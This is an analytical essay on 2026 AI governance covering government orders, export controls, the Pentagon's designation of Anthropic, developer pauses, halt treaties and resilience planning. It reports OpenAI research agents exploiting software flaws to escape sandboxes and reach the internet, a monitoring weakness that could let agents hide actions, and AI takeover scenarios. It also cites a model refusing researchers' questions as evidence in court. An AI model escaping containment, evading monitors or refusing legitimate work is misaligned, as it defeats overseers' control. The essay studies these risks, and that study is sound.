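Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute, with published reasons and technical evidence. This is a reasonable request, although a process with all those features would have struggled to act within three days of a release. The EU's procedure has most of these features and has not yet removed a model.

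The government could also make a request instead of issuing an order. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A request can be quicker than an order and easier to fit to the case, but the company is free to refuse, as Anthropic reportedly had.

### Cutting off chips or cloud service

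Export controls can also target a company instead of a model. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and suppliers need a licence to send them goods or technology covered by US export rules, which officials often refuse to grant. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, making it harder for the company to buy advanced American chips. Zhipu still released a new generation of open-weight models that July. A listing slows a developer's growth, but it does not disable the chips the company already has or withdraw any of its models.

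A cloud company can act faster because the chips stay in its own buildings. If a developer trains on rented machines, the cloud company can stop the training run by closing the account, either under its contract or on a government's orders. Other customers can keep working, so this is much less disruptive than cutting power to the whole site. It works less well against a developer that owns its data centres, or one that has already copied the weights elsewhere and can rent machines from another supplier.

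Cloud companies also sell access to finished models, but each may control only part of a model's supply. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through its own services and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of those three had dropped the model in June, customers could still have reached it through the other two or through Anthropic. Only Anthropic, or a government with power over it, could close all four routes at once.

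### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

A government can also act against a developer as its customer. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Courts treated the two designations differently.

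A federal court in California struck down the first designation on 27 August. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge found that it broke the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy. Soon afterwards, a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The second designation was still in force, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one.

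The appeals court did not find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the first law concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a military system, but the second covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The court accepted that a model which might refuse instructions during an operation could pose this second kind of risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one government agency. The court also excused the Pentagon for skipping steps the law requires before an exclusion. Anthropic was still contesting the ruling in mid-November.

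Other companies also had to change their work. The designation lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' and subcontractors' work, and earlier in the year the Pentagon had asked contractors to certify that they weren't using them. It had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activity involving Anthropic. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove the products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. MeriTalk reported after the first court decisions that contractors could still use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon. President Trump had gone further and ordered all federal agencies to cut ties with the company, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported in April that the California court had already blocked that wider ban.

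The Pentagon wanted a model with fewer limits. It was not trying to protect the public from a dangerous one, and the public could use Claude throughout. The case is still relevant because a government could apply the same law to a developer that really was dangerous. This would keep the developer's product out of defence work and reduce the company's income, but it would not restrict training. The case also gives companies a reason to be suspicious the next time an official calls one of them a security risk.

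### Developers' own suspensions

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it was slowing development. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's risk framework.

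OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models by September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. For 11 days, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer rewards a model for good results, and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

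OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research environments. Some of them found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which they used to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in a lot of web software. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found, barred the research environments from the internet and resumed training on 1 October.

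A developer can do this faster and more precisely than any government because it knows which training run caused the problem, doesn't need to go to court, and can fix the problem while the work is stopped. No regulator had the access to run such a test in September.

The developer also decides when the pause ends, and outsiders find it hard to check that decision. OpenAI announced the result on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training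 after security overhaul* (2026). Their review is a good argument for outside audits, which can't stop a developer but can help a government decide whether it needs to intervene.

A pause also delays the developer while its rivals keep working, and a longer pause puts it at a greater disadvantage. An eleven-day pause does the developer little harm, but a company is much less certain to stop for a year voluntarily, which is one reason some people want restrictions that bind all developers.

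### How far these measures reach

Every intervention that stopped something in 2026 involved a company that either wanted to stop or was prepared to obey. Anthropic disabled its models within hours of an order it considered mistaken, because it is an American company subject to American courts and has a planned stock market listing to protect. The Commerce Department could not have expected the same result from sending that order to Moonshot AI, even though Anthropic found that Moonshot's model could do everything in the Amazon report.

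A foreign government can still pressure a developer through what the developer needs from abroad, such as chips, cloud services or European customers, but this pressure weakens as the developer finds substitutes. A state-backed project that has enough chips at home and sells nothing abroad would lose very little from a fine or a sales ban. MAIM's supporters worry most about this kind of project.

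Open-weight models are even harder to restrain. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, as Arab48 explains, so the Commission could fine the developer and demand that it stop distributing the files. Neither step would recall the copies people had already downloaded. A government that wants to be able to withdraw a model therefore has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

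## The case for restricting AI development everywhere

Taking one model off the market achieves little if another company is about to release a similar one, and advocates of broad restrictions think this will usually be the case. If several developers are close behind the leader, stopping the leader only changes who builds the dangerous system and perhaps delays it by a few months.

### The replacement argument

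Stopping one developer gains, at most, the time the next one needs to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that if the United States alone paused, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the paper expects the next developer to catch up in a couple of years. A government that wants a ten-year delay therefore has to stop every developer that could catch up within ten years, which is why proposals for long delays cover the whole world. These estimates are rough, and they measure only the time needed to match today's best models, which are an unknown distance from superintelligence.

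The argument also assumes that the danger comes from the kind of system, whoever builds it. A government would gain a lot by stopping a careless company if a careful rival could then build the system safely. Scher and colleagues think no developer can be careful enough, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem). An automated process sets the hundreds of billions of weights that produce a model's goals, and nobody can correct those goals by hand. On their view, if a government stopped the careless company, a conscientious one would build the same dangerous thing a few months later. Amodei (2026) disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their models, so it matters a good deal which developer is in front.

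Several company leaders say they would like to slow down, but each risks losing customers, investors and researchers if it does so first. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points to a rule OpenAI adopted in 2025 that lets it loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them. A restriction that bound every company at once would remove this reason to hurry.

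### The Halt and its alternatives

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the one it favours, states build the Off Switch and later use it for a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that lasts until researchers can justify resuming. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control everyone else's development. Light-Touch resembles the present. Threat of Sabotage is close to MAIM. The paper rates how much of each major risk remains in each scenario:

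| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These judgements, which favour the Halt, come from two researchers in a paper that argues for it. They argue that a National Project would start an arms race and could end with a system its builders cannot control. They think Light-Touch probably can't last, because governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. Until then, companies will go on releasing powerful open-weight models. They consider Threat of Sabotage stable only while states can see into one another's projects and damage them, and new training methods could make that impossible.

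The paper also concedes that a Halt would be difficult to implement and is "not a complete strategy". It provides time, which people must then use to solve the alignment problem.

### What a halt agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues describe such a halt in unusual detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on an executive council that could later admit other members. The coalition would attract more states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could sanction countries that didn't join.

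The agreement limits training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, so no developer could legally train another model on the scale of either. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

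Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that. At that rate, 16 chips would need roughly two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and roughly four years to reach the ceiling. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban.

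To check compliance, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence work and surprise inspections. They reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Once the chips were in known places, inspectors would have to determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first, inspectors would probably need continuing physical access. The coalition would try to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to reduce the number of visits.

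The most contentious part is a ban on some research. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without asking anyone's permission. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. A single discovery can also speed up progress beyond this trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was worth about two years of progress.

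They think the research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Officials would interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The ban seems harder to enforce than the chip controls, because a data centre's heavy electricity use makes it easier to detect than a researcher, who may need only a notebook.

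The coalition would lift the restrictions once alignment research had a record of success over many years and experts agreed that its methods worked. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They are less sure it would be sufficient if adopted later, partly because once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to control who ran it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

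### Buildings, chips or superintelligence itself

The best-known American proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop all building of AI data centres, including projects under way, and all upgrades to existing ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the U.S. Senate bill in March 2026. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

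The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release. Congress would also have to protect jobs, share the wealth that AI creates, let local communities refuse data centres, and keep the centres from raising electricity bills. Most of these conditions have little to do with a dangerous model. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, but WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber.

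ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, opposes the idea. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, give three reasons why a domestic ban would not prevent superintelligence:

- Companies would spend more on better algorithms. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, and an equivalent now costs about $73.
- Companies already have a great many data centres, and more efficient algorithms would let them run much more powerful models on the same machines.
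- Companies could build abroad, for example in the United Arab Emirates.

The objection about algorithms is strong, although some of the fall in GPT-2's cost must come from faster and cheaper chips. The objection about existing sites is also strong, because the bill would prevent companies from upgrading these sites but not from training on the hardware they already have. Relocation is a weaker objection to this bill, because it would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. An American company could still move its plans and staff to the Gulf, but it would have difficulty taking the chips.

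Leahy and Alfour want countries to prohibit superintelligence itself. They don't object to one country doing this alone, because they think nobody could control such a system and no country loses by giving it up. They also want international rules on the things used to make superintelligence, such as chips and today's models, but these rules would take effect only when enough countries have joined.

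A ban on superintelligence would be hard to translate into daily rules, because a developer doesn't know how capable a model will be until it has trained it. Scher and colleagues note that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. A regulator would therefore need an earlier sign that it can measure, such as the number of chips or computing operations used. So although Leahy and Alfour object to rules about buildings, their proposal would also mostly involve monitoring hardware day to day. Their rules would differ in applying to many countries at once.

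Krueger (2026) goes furthest, proposing in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* to scrap AI chips and chip factories. His plan relies on an international agreement that lets countries check on one another. Governments could buy out the companies and pay generously for surrendered chips. Some experts would remain under surveillance to prevent them from starting again in secret.

Advanced chip production would be hard to hide because it depends on a few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. It relies on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, with lenses from the German firm Zeiss. Krueger says consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in a decade. But TSMC also makes chips for phones and laptops, and he doesn't explain which of its production lines would stay open.

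Scher and colleagues considered removing the chips but decided against it. They accept that removal would make cheating much slower, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the factories and data centres. If the chips survive, a country that abandons the agreement could move quickly and leave others little time to react. They took that risk so that people could keep using existing AI, and because they thought governments were more likely to agree to a deal that kept the chips. Krueger would answer that every year of delay leaves more chips in the world and more countries able to make them. He fears that governments that wait will end up spying on everyone who owns a computer, or bombing data centres in a panic after a disaster.

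### Slowing down together

A milder proposal would let development continue at a pace set by agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting that pace. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. It asks for the ability to slow development but doesn't yet call for a slowdown.

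In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down now. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Since then, AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

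Under the plan proposed by Anthropic's CEO, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also supported him but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back what they had built. Holding back finished models, like withdrawing from the EU market, would do nothing about a model that escapes during testing.

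Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the laws Amodei called for on 30 November. Among other things, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an authority could block training or release if a model fell short of the safety standard for its level of ability. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, while continuing smaller research projects.

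Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is hopelessly inadequate and that companies need to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more model generations separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous level, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. The wait Amodei wants in law would add up to a year or a year and a half over the same six generations. That is a more serious delay, but developers could keep working with their older models in the meantime.

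In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and that a cap limit the share used to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year. They say this most likely would not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

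Amodei supports measures similar to Larsen and Dean's, but for different reasons. He calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and hopes that a slower pace will be enough. Larsen and Dean see the slower pace as preparation for stricter limits. Their disagreement becomes important after the first year.

### Enforcing a broad rule against one violator

Governments have to enforce even a worldwide rule against particular people and places. When an inspector finds an undeclared cluster of chips, they must act against one building and one owner. If the owner is a company in a member state, that state's government can use fines, court orders and the police. The American bill would let the energy secretary issue subpoenas and inspect sites, and Amodei's proposed authority would stop individual training runs.

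Enforcement becomes difficult when the violator is a state. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those fail, countries may use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Leahy and Alfour suggest export controls, tariffs and trade embargoes, and then refer to a right of self-defence against countries that pursue superintelligence. Both phrases could include sabotage or an air strike.

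In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for a worldwide ban and argued that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Krueger recalls that people considered this a fringe view at the time. He notes that two years later Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who had far better connections to industry and government, were also writing about states attacking AI projects. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues start from that claim in arguing for a treaty.

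At the top of the scale, a halt relies on the same threats as MAIM. The resemblance is closest for the United States and China, which would be the main enforcers and the countries best able to cheat. But an agreement would make enforcement against one violator more useful, because the violator's rivals would already be under the same restrictions and could not simply take over the work. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is also much easier to state in advance and to check than the moment when AI systems begin to do AI research by themselves.

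### Cost, power and disarmament

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would hurt the AI industry and financial markets and would mean giving up useful technology. Rodriguez replies that people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do now, and that businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit existing AI. This is a good answer for current services, but a weaker one for the benefits that future models might have brought. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and if he is right, a halt of several decades would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. Scher and colleagues would reduce the loss somewhat by exempting specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

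Their main reply is that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but not that they are right. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand will find a halt much harder to justify.

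A halt would also give governments great power. They would know where every large group of AI chips was, watch what people did with it, and keep track of several thousand researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse this. They think the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. They suggest limiting each authority to a narrow purpose, sharing control between countries and publishing what inspectors do. Their comparison is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but less so for someone who thinks it is decades away, because the surveillance would begin at once and the benefit might never come.

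Leahy and Alfour object to a data-centre ban in one country as "unilateral disarmament", since AI is already important in war and China would have no reason to follow. Their treaty avoids this by binding nobody until enough countries have joined. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could safely do more alone than people assume. It puts Chinese companies about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and says they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If the leaders slow down, the followers have less to copy and slow down too. Limits on American companies' chips or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This is a good argument for a modest slowdown, but a lead of about a year would not protect the United States during a halt lasting decades.

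The governments that matter most are not interested for now. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, so they would start with measures that build confidence between governments and have the stricter terms ready in case leaders change their minds. The hotline for AI incidents that the White House has arranged with China would be one such measure, but it does not limit what either country can build.

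## The case for resilience and restraint instead of force

Sabotage could start a war, and neither the United States nor China seems to want a worldwide halt. A government that decides it can't rely on either option can still reduce the damage that a dangerous developer or AI system could do to its people. It can also make its own AI projects less frightening to rivals, so that they have less reason to attack. Much of this work needs no treaty, and developers could keep developing AI while governments did it.

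### Riding out the arrival of advanced AI

In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out an attack can still retaliate afterward, so its owner doesn't need to shoot first. Writing for RAND, an American policy research institute, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this kind of Cold War thinking to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They worry that governments expect the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and that this expectation is driving an all-out race.

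They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. A rival would then gain less by attacking American AI projects or by using its own AI to start a war.

Frelinger and Mueller intend Rideout to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it. This is sensible if nobody knows how much the first state with AGI will gain. A state that stakes everything on coming first is in trouble if it comes second, while one that slows down alone may fall behind and be no safer. Being able to absorb a shock helps in both cases.

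*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, also for RAND, makes a similar proposal with more detail about the hardening. He would hide and disperse parts of the country's AI infrastructure, defend them against physical and digital attack, and add spare capacity. Outside the AI industry, he would protect critical infrastructure, greatly improve cybersecurity, and prepare services to keep working in a reduced form. He also wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Unlike Rideout's plan, his explicitly includes keeping up in the race, because a country that fell far behind might do something desperate.

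Mazarr rejects MAIM because he thinks the threat isn't credible. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which worked because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation.

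His alternative assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country dominate the rest. If AI improves itself as fast as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, resilience that takes many years to build could come too late.

Hardening data centres by hiding, dispersing and defending them would make them difficult for a rival to sabotage, but also difficult for inspectors to find under a halt agreement. If a rogue AI were running on them, even the country's own government might struggle to shut it down, so a state that followed Mazarr's advice would need a reliable off switch.

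There is also a commercial case for resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life because companies are adding unpredictable agents to already complicated, tightly connected systems. A country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting its losses from accidents. In a hypothetical example, one country earns 100 a year from AI and loses 60 to accidents, while a slower one earns 70 and loses 20. The slower country is 10 a year better off and will eventually overtake the leader. This argument gives governments a reason to invest in resilience even if they don't believe in superintelligence.

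### Keeping control possible

A country that can survive many ordinary accidents could still be helpless against an AI system that nobody can stop. Gruetzemacher proposes one kind of resilience for dealing with such a system and another for the harm done by emergency shutdowns.

The first kind tries to ensure that people could always regain control, even at great cost. Experts would list the ways in which an AI system could become impossible to stop, work out what must remain true for people to stop it, and then build those conditions into physical equipment. Gruetzemacher gives two examples:

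- Robots would need regular cryptographic permission from infrastructure that people control. The hardware or firmware would enforce this, so new software could not override it. A robot cut off from the people in charge would stop working.
- Large power plants and grids would keep a physical shutdown that people operate and that nobody can disable by hacking alone. Restarting would require two people to authenticate themselves in person.

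He would also monitor the equipment used for genetic engineering, since many accounts of an AI takeover involve an engineered pathogen. This would hinder terrorists too.

The aim is to block the attacks that would reliably work. An AI system would then have to try uncertain ones, such as persuading people to help it, which might fail or reveal what it was doing.

Gruetzemacher considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI down. That seems right for some measures, but a rule for every robot would affect manufacturers across the world. He concedes that many of these measures may achieve little unless most countries adopt them, so resilience still depends partly on the international agreement it was meant to avoid. He is also unsure which organisation could manage such a large project.

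### Making an emergency shutdown less harmful

The second kind of resilience prepares society for the government's own response. If a rogue AI is spreading through data centres and networks, officials may have to switch off systems that hospitals, food suppliers and banks rely on. They may hesitate too long if they expect the shutdown to kill many people. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, had already argued for comprehensive emergency protocols. Gruetzemacher adds that the country must be able to survive the measures in those protocols.

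He would begin with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe and how losing infrastructure would affect supplies. He writes that no state has acted on this research. Medicines and power also need attention, and losing natural gas in winter could be especially dangerous in cold countries. The American government may have plans for disruption on this scale, but the public can't tell how good they are.

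These preparations would also be useful in a war, a pandemic or an ordinary cyberattack, so the money would not be wasted if no rogue AI ever appeared. But officials who believe the country can cope with a week without networks may order a shutdown on weaker evidence than they should, and the people least able to cope will bear most of the harm.

Gruetzemacher thinks both kinds of resilience could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. A takeover would be harder to plan, and the threat of a shutdown would be more believable if people could survive the shutdown. This assumes the system weighs its chances and has something to gain by waiting. He notes that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

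### Showing that a lead is not a threat

Resilience protects a state from others, but it does nothing to reassure a rival that fears being conquered. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy another country's sovereignty, which they call "trampling". If rivals believed this, they would have less reason to start a war to prevent the United States from developing such AI first.

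Promises are easy to make, so Patell and Guest look for ones that would be damaging to break. They model the problem as a game in which the leading state signals restraint and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Let *V* be what an aggressive leader would gain by using that advantage against the rival, and *m* the loss attached to the signal.

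If the leader loses *m* only when it breaks its promise, trampling is worth *V* − *m* and keeping the promise is worth zero, so even an aggressive leader will keep the promise if *m* is at least as large as *V*. But if the leader spends *m* up front whatever it does later, trampling is worth *V* − *m* and restraint is worth −*m*. An aggressive leader is still better off by *V* if it tramples, so it will spend *m* to look peaceful and then attack. Spending a lot of money on goodwill is therefore weak evidence that a leader will show restraint. To deter trampling, the penalty has to depend on what the leader does once it has the power.

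There are two difficulties. The gain from dominating the world could be far larger than any penalty a government would accept today, and the people making the promise may change their minds or leave office before they have the power to break it.

Several measures would make promises a little harder to break without requiring new technology. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. AI companies could add respect for sovereignty to the documents that set out how their models should behave, although training does not reliably make models follow these documents. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. This requirement would need to cover attacks by AI-designed weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more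 than a week.

Under Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas, the United States would give up some control. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little influence and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The United States could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or that stop working inside a rival's borders. The second kind is easier to design because the weapons only have to detect their location. Rivals would still have to check that the United States had no weapons without these limits. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and they aren't sure that it should.

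Restraint doesn't have to be completely convincing, though. A rival will attack only if it is sufficiently worried that a decisive advantage is possible, that America will get it, and that America would use it to trample others. Suppose the rival thinks each of these has an even chance, given the ones before it. The chance of being trampled is then one in eight, and a signal that halved the last probability would reduce it to one in sixteen. That could be enough to dissuade a government weighing the risk of nuclear war from attacking. Some signals of restraint could backfire, however, by suggesting that America already has a new weapon.

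President Trump's talk of winning at AI sends the opposite message. A more basic limitation is that restraint addresses only half of the fear behind MAIM. A rival might believe that America doesn't want to dominate anyone and still worry that an American company will lose control of its AI.

### Why racing may not pay

If the leader's rivals worry about losing control, the leader should worry too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from this point and argues that racing is bad even for the likely winner. It first presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the table, your payoff comes first and your rival's second. The numbers show only how each side ranks the outcomes.

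| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because racing makes several catastrophes more likely. A misaligned AI might take over, but even an obedient one could help a dictator or provoke a preventive war. Solving alignment would not remove the last two dangers, and the laws and agreements that might do so take time. Racing also leaves less time for safety research, since doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

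This change isn't enough to stop the race, because racing still scores higher in both cases (1 rather than 0, and 4 rather than 3). The argument also depends on the gain from racing alone being smaller than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would let one country dominate another. The leader might need to be many generations ahead, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got that far.

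If these doubts bring the prize for racing alone below 3, each side does best by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. Each side's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so inspections or credible promises can change the outcome. They would not change it in the original game, because racing is the better choice there even against a rival who is certain to hold back.

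Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think states can influence whether their rivals race, mainly through cooperation and perhaps through carefully designed deterrence, so they don't rule out something like MAIM. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, to the analysis could create conditions for cooperation. Both arguments require leaders to believe in the risks, because a government that thinks AI is safe and the prize enormous will still see the payoffs in the original table.

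### Resilience against a much more capable system

Cooperation between governments might prevent a rogue AI, but it would not protect power grids from one that already existed. Many people who expect superintelligence think resilience would fail too, because defenders prepare for the attacks they can imagine and a far more capable system would find others. Gruetzemacher says people have done so little work on managing a loss of control because they assumed it was unmanageable.

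He replies that defenders don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if they rely on physical and mathematical limits it can't get around. As far as anyone knows, breaking a good cipher would take more computing than even a very capable system could do, and no hacker can remotely flip a switch that isn't connected to a computer.

The limits may well hold, but real equipment has flaws, like the previously unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in its September tests. People also have to hold the keys and operate the switches. If an AI system had a 1% chance of persuading one of them on each attempt, 100 independent attempts would give it about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Each failure would also give someone a chance to raise the alarm, so the risk would depend heavily on whether people reported these attempts.

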